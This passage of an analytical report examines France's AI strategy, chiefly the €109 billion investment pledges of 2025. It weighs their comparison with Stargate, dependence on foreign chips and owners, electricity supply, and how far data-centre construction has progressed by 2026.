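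The Act's rules for the makers of general-purpose models follow a separate timetable. In September 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *ENISA teste Mythos 5 et GPT‑6 Astra, premiers contrôles AI Act* (Levy, 2026). The article, from the small French outlet Brief IA, described the tests as the first checks under the Act. They suggest that Europe can examine the leading models even though it is behind in AI.

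Enforcement also needs staff, and a budget report from the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, warned that limited resources could hamper regulation, particularly at the data-protection authority and the media regulator Arcom. The same report criticised the state for investing too little in AI, so regulation and investment, the two halves of Macron's programme, were competing for the same public money.

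Both of the models that ENISA tested were American, so being strict with them did not hurt any French company. Strictness would be harder if a test found something dangerous in a frontier model from Mistral, because a French government would then have to decide whether to delay the release and risk falling behind again.

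## The €109 billion: pledges, comparison with Stargate and results

A French company would have needed far more computing power than France had in early 2025 to build a frontier model, and Macron expected the €109 billion to pay for much of it. The Élysée reached that total by adding up separate promises from companies and investment funds, each with its own timetable and several with no fixed amount.

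### Who pledged what

The table combines the pledges that Piquard reported on 9 February with a list that Stargardter compiled for Reuters a day later from the Élysée and the companies. That list covers only some of the investors. The business site Managers puts the Emirati campus at one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

| Investor | Sum | Purpose | First announced |
|---|---|---|---|
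| United Arab Emirates (MGX and partners) | €30–50 billion | One-gigawatt data-centre campus | 6 February 2025 |
| Brookfield (Canada) | €20 billion by 2030 | €15 billion for data centres, chiefly at Cambrai; the rest for related infrastructure and renewable energy | 8 February 2025 |
| Fluidstack (AI cloud company) | €10 billion in a first phase | Supercomputer running on nuclear power | On the list of 10 February 2025 |
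| Amazon (United States) | €6 billion by 2031 | Cloud infrastructure | May 2024 for €1.2 billion of it |
| Digital Realty (United States) | Up to €6 billion | Data centres around Paris and in Marseille | On the list of 10 February 2025 |
| Apollo (United States) | $5 billion (about €4.8 billion) | Energy for AI | On the list of 10 February 2025 |
| Iliad (France) | €3 billion | €2.5 billion of it for data centres | 7 February 2025 |
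| Equinix (United States) | €0.63 billion | Data centres around Paris and in Bordeaux | On the list of 10 February 2025 |
| Mistral AI (France) | "Several billion" euros | Its own data centre in Essonne, south of Paris | By 9 February 2025 |
| Orange and Thales (France) | No figure | Not specified | Macron named them on 9 February 2025 |
| Bpifrance (French public bank) | €10 billion by 2029 | French AI companies; probably outside the total | 7 February 2025 |

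Excluding Bpifrance and the entries without a figure, the pledges from everyone except the Emirates total about €50 billion. The Emirati pledge of €30 billion to €50 billion brings the total to between €80 billion and €100 billion. Mistral, Orange, Thales and the investors missing from Stargardter's list could plausibly supply the €9 billion still needed if the Emirati pledge is counted at its maximum, but they would have trouble supplying the €29 billion needed if it is counted at its minimum. The Élysée therefore very probably used a figure at or near the maximum. With the minimum, Macron would have announced about €89 billion, 18% less.

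Some of the other promises were also tentative. Digital Realty's total "could reach" €6 billion, and Fluidstack had signed a memorandum of understanding with the government, but such documents usually don't commit anyone to spending money.

It's less clear whether the €109 billion includes Bpifrance's €10 billion. In his speech of 10 February, Macron called the €109 billion private investment, "foreign and French", which should rule out a public bank. The totals are weak evidence that Bpifrance was excluded, because with its money and the top of the Emirati range, the pledges come to €110 billion even without Mistral. But Bpifrance could still be included if the Emirati figure was lower.

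Even if the Élysée left out Bpifrance's own pledge, the public bank is an investor in the largest "private" project, the Emirati campus. The government's press kit for its 2026 investment summit, Choose France (2026), lists MGX and Bpifrance as the investors extending the campus. Direct state spending on AI is much smaller. *L'entreprise 5.0*, a Senate report on AI in business (Michallet and Garnier, 2026), puts the first two phases of the national AI strategy, from 2018 to 2025, at €2.4 billion.

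The Emirati, Brookfield and Iliad pledges, together worth up to €73 billion, or two thirds of the €109 billion, had been made only days before Macron gave his total. Amazon's €1.2 billion is the only pledge on the list that clearly dates from an earlier year. In his speech Macron said investors were "confirming" the €109 billion, which was more accurate than calling it new.

### Was it the French equivalent of Stargate?

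In absolute terms, Stargate was more than four times the size of the French sum, with Piquard converting its $500 billion into €485 billion. Macron was comparing the two in proportion to each country's size when he told investors they were "exactly the same if we compare France to the US". Whether that holds depends on whether size is measured by population or gross domestic product (GDP), as these rounded figures for 2024 show.

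| | France | United States | France as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | €109 billion | €485 billion | 22% |
| Population | 68 million | 340 million | 20% |
| Pledge per person | €1,600 | €1,430 | 112% |
| GDP | €2.9 trillion | €28 trillion | 10% |
| Pledge as a share of GDP | 3.8% | 1.7% | More than double |

Macron's claim is correct by population, but only with the top of the Emirati range, since €89 billion would come to about €1,300 per person, slightly less than the American figure. By GDP, France promised far more than its share. The Groupe d'études géopolitiques (2025), a Paris think tank, puts the French economy at about a tenth of the American one, so a proportional French Stargate would have cost only about €50 billion.

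Both totals are pledges over several years. Stargate's backers planned to spend their total in four years, or about €121 billion a year. The French pledges that have deadlines run to 2029, 2030 or 2031. If investors spread the €109 billion evenly over six years, France would get about €18 billion a year, 15% of Stargate's rate.

The main flaw in the comparison is that it sets a whole country's list of investments against one American project. The French total includes Amazon's cloud services and Equinix's eleven data centres, whereas Stargate excludes nearly everything that Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were building in the United States. According to the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, the American technology giants spent more than 100 billion on data centres and computing power in 2024 alone, up more than 35% in a year.

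The same distortion affects a statistic that French politicians like to quote. Michallet and Garnier report that France attracted $69 billion of foreign investment in data centres in 2025, more than twice as much as the United States. They explain in a footnote that the figures exclude domestic investment, and so most of Amazon, Google and Meta's giant projects in the United States.

Macron's comparison fairly described French ambition per head, but viewers would have been wrong to conclude from it that France had matched the American effort.

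### Does it make France less dependent?

Critics first point to foreign ownership. The two largest pledges came from Abu Dhabi and Canada, and even Data4, the French data-centre company that is to run Brookfield's sites, has belonged to Brookfield since 2023. Stanciuc's *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* (2026) described the strategy as resting on "other people's billions".

The Institut Veblen, a French economic think tank, argues that being on French soil does not make infrastructure sovereign, since American companies are involved in most of the projects. It cites the Cloud Act, a US law that lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when the servers are abroad. This is a strong objection to relying on Amazon's French data centres for sensitive work, but a weaker one to a site that Emirati investors own and Mistral uses, because an American company that only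 sells the chips does not hold the customers' data.

Chips are a deeper dependence. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, is a partner in the Emirati-backed campus along with Mistral. Comparing the cost per gigawatt in different plans gives some idea of how much money goes on chips. In November 2026 Macron said one gigawatt of computing capacity would cost about €50 billion, according to *IA : Macron veut doter l’Europe d’un gigawatt de capacité de calcul* (Njeh, 2026). The Japanese investor SoftBank expects to pay €45 billion for 3.1 gigawatts in northern France, or less than €15 billion per gigawatt. The most likely explanation is that Macron's figure includes the chips and SoftBank's mostly doesn't. If so, chips make up around two thirds of the cost of an equipped data centre, and most of the money spent on them would leave France.

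French companies such as SiPearl, VSora and Kalray design processors, but none can replace Nvidia in a project of this size. The conservative think tank Institut Thomas More (2025) summed up French semiconductor policy as spending billions of euros to keep lagging behind.

Macron answers that French companies will use the capacity. One example is Mistral, which presented its own centre as a way to secure its independence and is also taking part in the Emirati campus. A government-commissioned working group, the Groupe de travail numérique (2026), argues more broadly that France has too few data centres for its own needs. More than half the electricity that French digital services consume is used abroad, and the environment agency ADEME expects the share to reach two thirds if nothing changes.

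The best evidence for Macron's side is probably the American order of June 2026 that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's most advanced models. French data centres would not have restored access to those models, but they would have let French companies keep running Mistral's models, or any others whose files they already had. A foreign government can't easily take back installed chips, though it can refuse to sell the next generation.

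This argument holds only if French users are guaranteed access to the machines. Otherwise investors will rent them to whoever pays most, and the best customers may well be American AI companies. Njeh reported that in November 2026 Macron called for part of Europe's computing capacity to be reserved for European users, which suggests that the 2025 pledges had not already secured this.

*Plan DATA CENTERS* (2026), from Nous Président !, the presidential campaign of the left-wing deputy François Ruffin, accepts that French researchers, companies and public services need computing capacity of their own. Ruffin objects that most of the value goes to the United States while the state "rolls out the red carpet" and asks for nothing in return. The Institut Montaigne, a liberal think tank politically far from Ruffin, also concluded that the €109 billion would not by itself give France strategic control,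 since data centres are only one part of the AI value chain.

So the investment can free France from having to compute abroad, which is useful, but each new site would increase the country's dependence on American chips and foreign owners. Energy Connects' *Macron’s G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and Data Centers* noted that France remained heavily dependent on American technology in June 2026, and that even its intelligence service used software from the American company Palantir.

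### Is there enough electricity?

Macron had a stronger case on electricity. He told investors that more than 75% of French electricity was nuclear and that France had exported 90 terawatt-hours the year before. Trump wanted to "drill, baby, drill", he said, but France only needed to "plug, baby, plug". The previous evening, he had assured France 2 viewers that the data centres would not take power from households.

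A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.8 terawatt-hours, so France's 2024 electricity exports could supply about ten gigawatts, ten times what the Emirati campus needs. They could not supply everything developers now want. In January 2026 developers were looking for 28.6 gigawatts in France, according to the Ministère de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique's *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026). At full power that would take about 250 terawatt-hours a year, nearly three times the exports. Actual consumption would be lower, because many of those projects will never go ahead and data centres don't run at full power all the time.

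An annual surplus also does not show whether a particular substation has spare capacity or whether there is enough power on a cold January evening. Piquard reported that data centres were already raising doubts about grid capacity around Paris and in Marseille, which had considered a moratorium on new ones. The Shift Project, a French think tank on energy and climate, warned that data centres could compete for power with electric transport and new factories.

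The government's best reply is that data centres will be built somewhere, and France has cleaner power than almost anywhere else. The working group noted that much of the computing done abroad for French users runs on far more carbon-intensive electricity. This argument is persuasive for services that French people would use anyway, but less so for extra capacity that investors build because France has made it easy.

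France had the generating capacity to support Macron's "Plug, baby, plug", but connecting data centres to the grid is harder. Even on the fast track that the grid operator RTE created for the largest sites, a connection takes three or four years. The first five sites are to get an initial 3.8 gigawatts between them around 2028 or 2029. In June 2026, officials and investors were still warning that grid limits and permits could delay projects (Chang, 2026, *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges*).

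Some communities welcome the giant sites and others object to them, according to Boursorama's *En France, l'arrivée d'énormes centres de données bouscule les territoires* (2026). Ruffin's campaign complains that towns learn about projects after the decision and that developers get favourable electricity rates. In April 2026 parliament adopted a law under which the largest data centres can become projects of "major national interest". The state can then amend local planning documents itself and give priority to the grid connection. The law will probably speed up building, but it will also strengthen the complaint that towns have no say.

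### What has been built since

In New Delhi in February 2026, Macron said that several data centres were under construction, with €58 billion of funding in 2025, according to Voice&Data. That is 53% of €109 billion. It is also almost exactly $69 billion converted to euros, so Macron was probably using the same statistic as the Senate report. If so, the figure counts foreign investment in data centres whether or not the investor was on the Élysée's list, and leaves out French investors such as Iliad and Mistral, so it doesn't measure progress on the 2025 pledges.

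A stronger claim attributed to Macron that month is that more than 60% of the money was already "deployed". The word can't plausibly mean spent, though it could mean that investors had signed contracts or merely found land. Sixty per cent of €109 billion is about €65 billion. The Emirati campus accounts for up to €50 billion of the total, and its grid connection agreement was signed only on 26 January 2026. Even if every other investor had already spent its full pledge, the total would have been only €59 billion.

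"Deployed" makes more sense as a count of projects that have a site, which is how the government measures progress. In January 2026 the ministry reported 63 suitable sites, up from the 35 in Macron's speech, and developers had secured 26 of them. Of the 13 investors who had made announcements at the AI Action Summit or the two Choose France events of 2025, more than 75% had secured a site or were about to. By June, 11 of the 13 (85%) had at least one site.

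Progress looks weaker when measured in electrical power. By January, developers had secured 5.8 of the 28.6 gigawatts they wanted, about a fifth. The Choose France press kit gives 6 gigawatts in two places and 15 in another for what appears to be the same quantity. The lower figure is more credible because it agrees with the ministry's. Securing a site is progress, since land and grid connections usually cause the delays in building data centres, but a secured site may still have nothing built on it.

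Progress at the best-known sites is uneven:

- **The Emirati-backed campus.** In February 2025 it had no location. It now has one at Fouju, south-east of Paris, where construction was under way by June 2026. ActuIA gives its planned size as 1.4 gigawatts, of which the fast track is to connect 700 megawatts first. MGX and Bpifrance were about to choose a second site, worth about €7.5 billion, and have raised the target for the whole project to 3 gigawatts.
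- **Cambrai.** Brookfield raised its pledge from €20 billion to €30 billion in June 2026 and added a second site at Escaudain, also in the north. The press kit's entry on Brookfield gives no opening date for either.
- **Mistral's centre in Essonne.** This had the earliest deadline of all, since the company said in February 2025 that it would open "in the coming months". Whatever capacity Mistral has gained there, Macron did not think it was enough. He said in November 2026 that a further gigawatt would allow the company to "stay in the competition".
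- **Fluidstack's supercomputer.** The company promised to have it running in 2026. That was always optimistic for one of the largest machines in the world, given how long even the fast track takes.

The state did not always push as hard as Macron had promised. His "Notre-Dame" method called for somebody to be in charge, but Michallet and Garnier found that the post of national AI coordinator was vacant from July 2025 to March 2026, which they called surprising for a national priority. A separate task force was helping data-centre developers during those months, so the vacancy probably hurt the wider AI strategy more than data-centre construction.

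New pledges have made the old ones harder to track. At the Choose France summit of 1 June 2026, the government announced 71 foreign projects worth €93 billion, most of it for AI. SoftBank alone promised up to €75 billion for 5 gigawatts of capacity, starting with the €45 billion for northern France by 2031, according to Reuters' *Factbox-Major investment pledges at Choose France summit*.

At their maximum, the new data-centre pledges in the press kit add up to about €110 billion, close to Chang's figure and more than the official total of €93 billion for all industries. That total therefore can't quite be the sum of the most optimistic scenarios, as ActuIA described it. The government seems to have counted only SoftBank's first €45 billion, a more cautious method than the one it apparently used for the Emirates in 2025.

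This new money doesn't show that investors have kept their 2025 promises. Brookfield's €30 billion includes the €20 billion that Macron counted in February 2025, which ActuIA also lists under the Choose France summit of May 2025. Adding up the totals from successive summits therefore counts that €20 billion more than once.

The announcements continued into the autumn. *Choose France* (2026), published by Le Monde Informatique on 26 November, reported several more data-centre projects. On 15 November, Macron had set a goal of one gigawatt of capacity for Europe before the end of 2028, at a cost of about €50 billion over five years. The Emirates had promised France a one-gigawatt campus, for up to €50 billion, three days before his France 2 interview.
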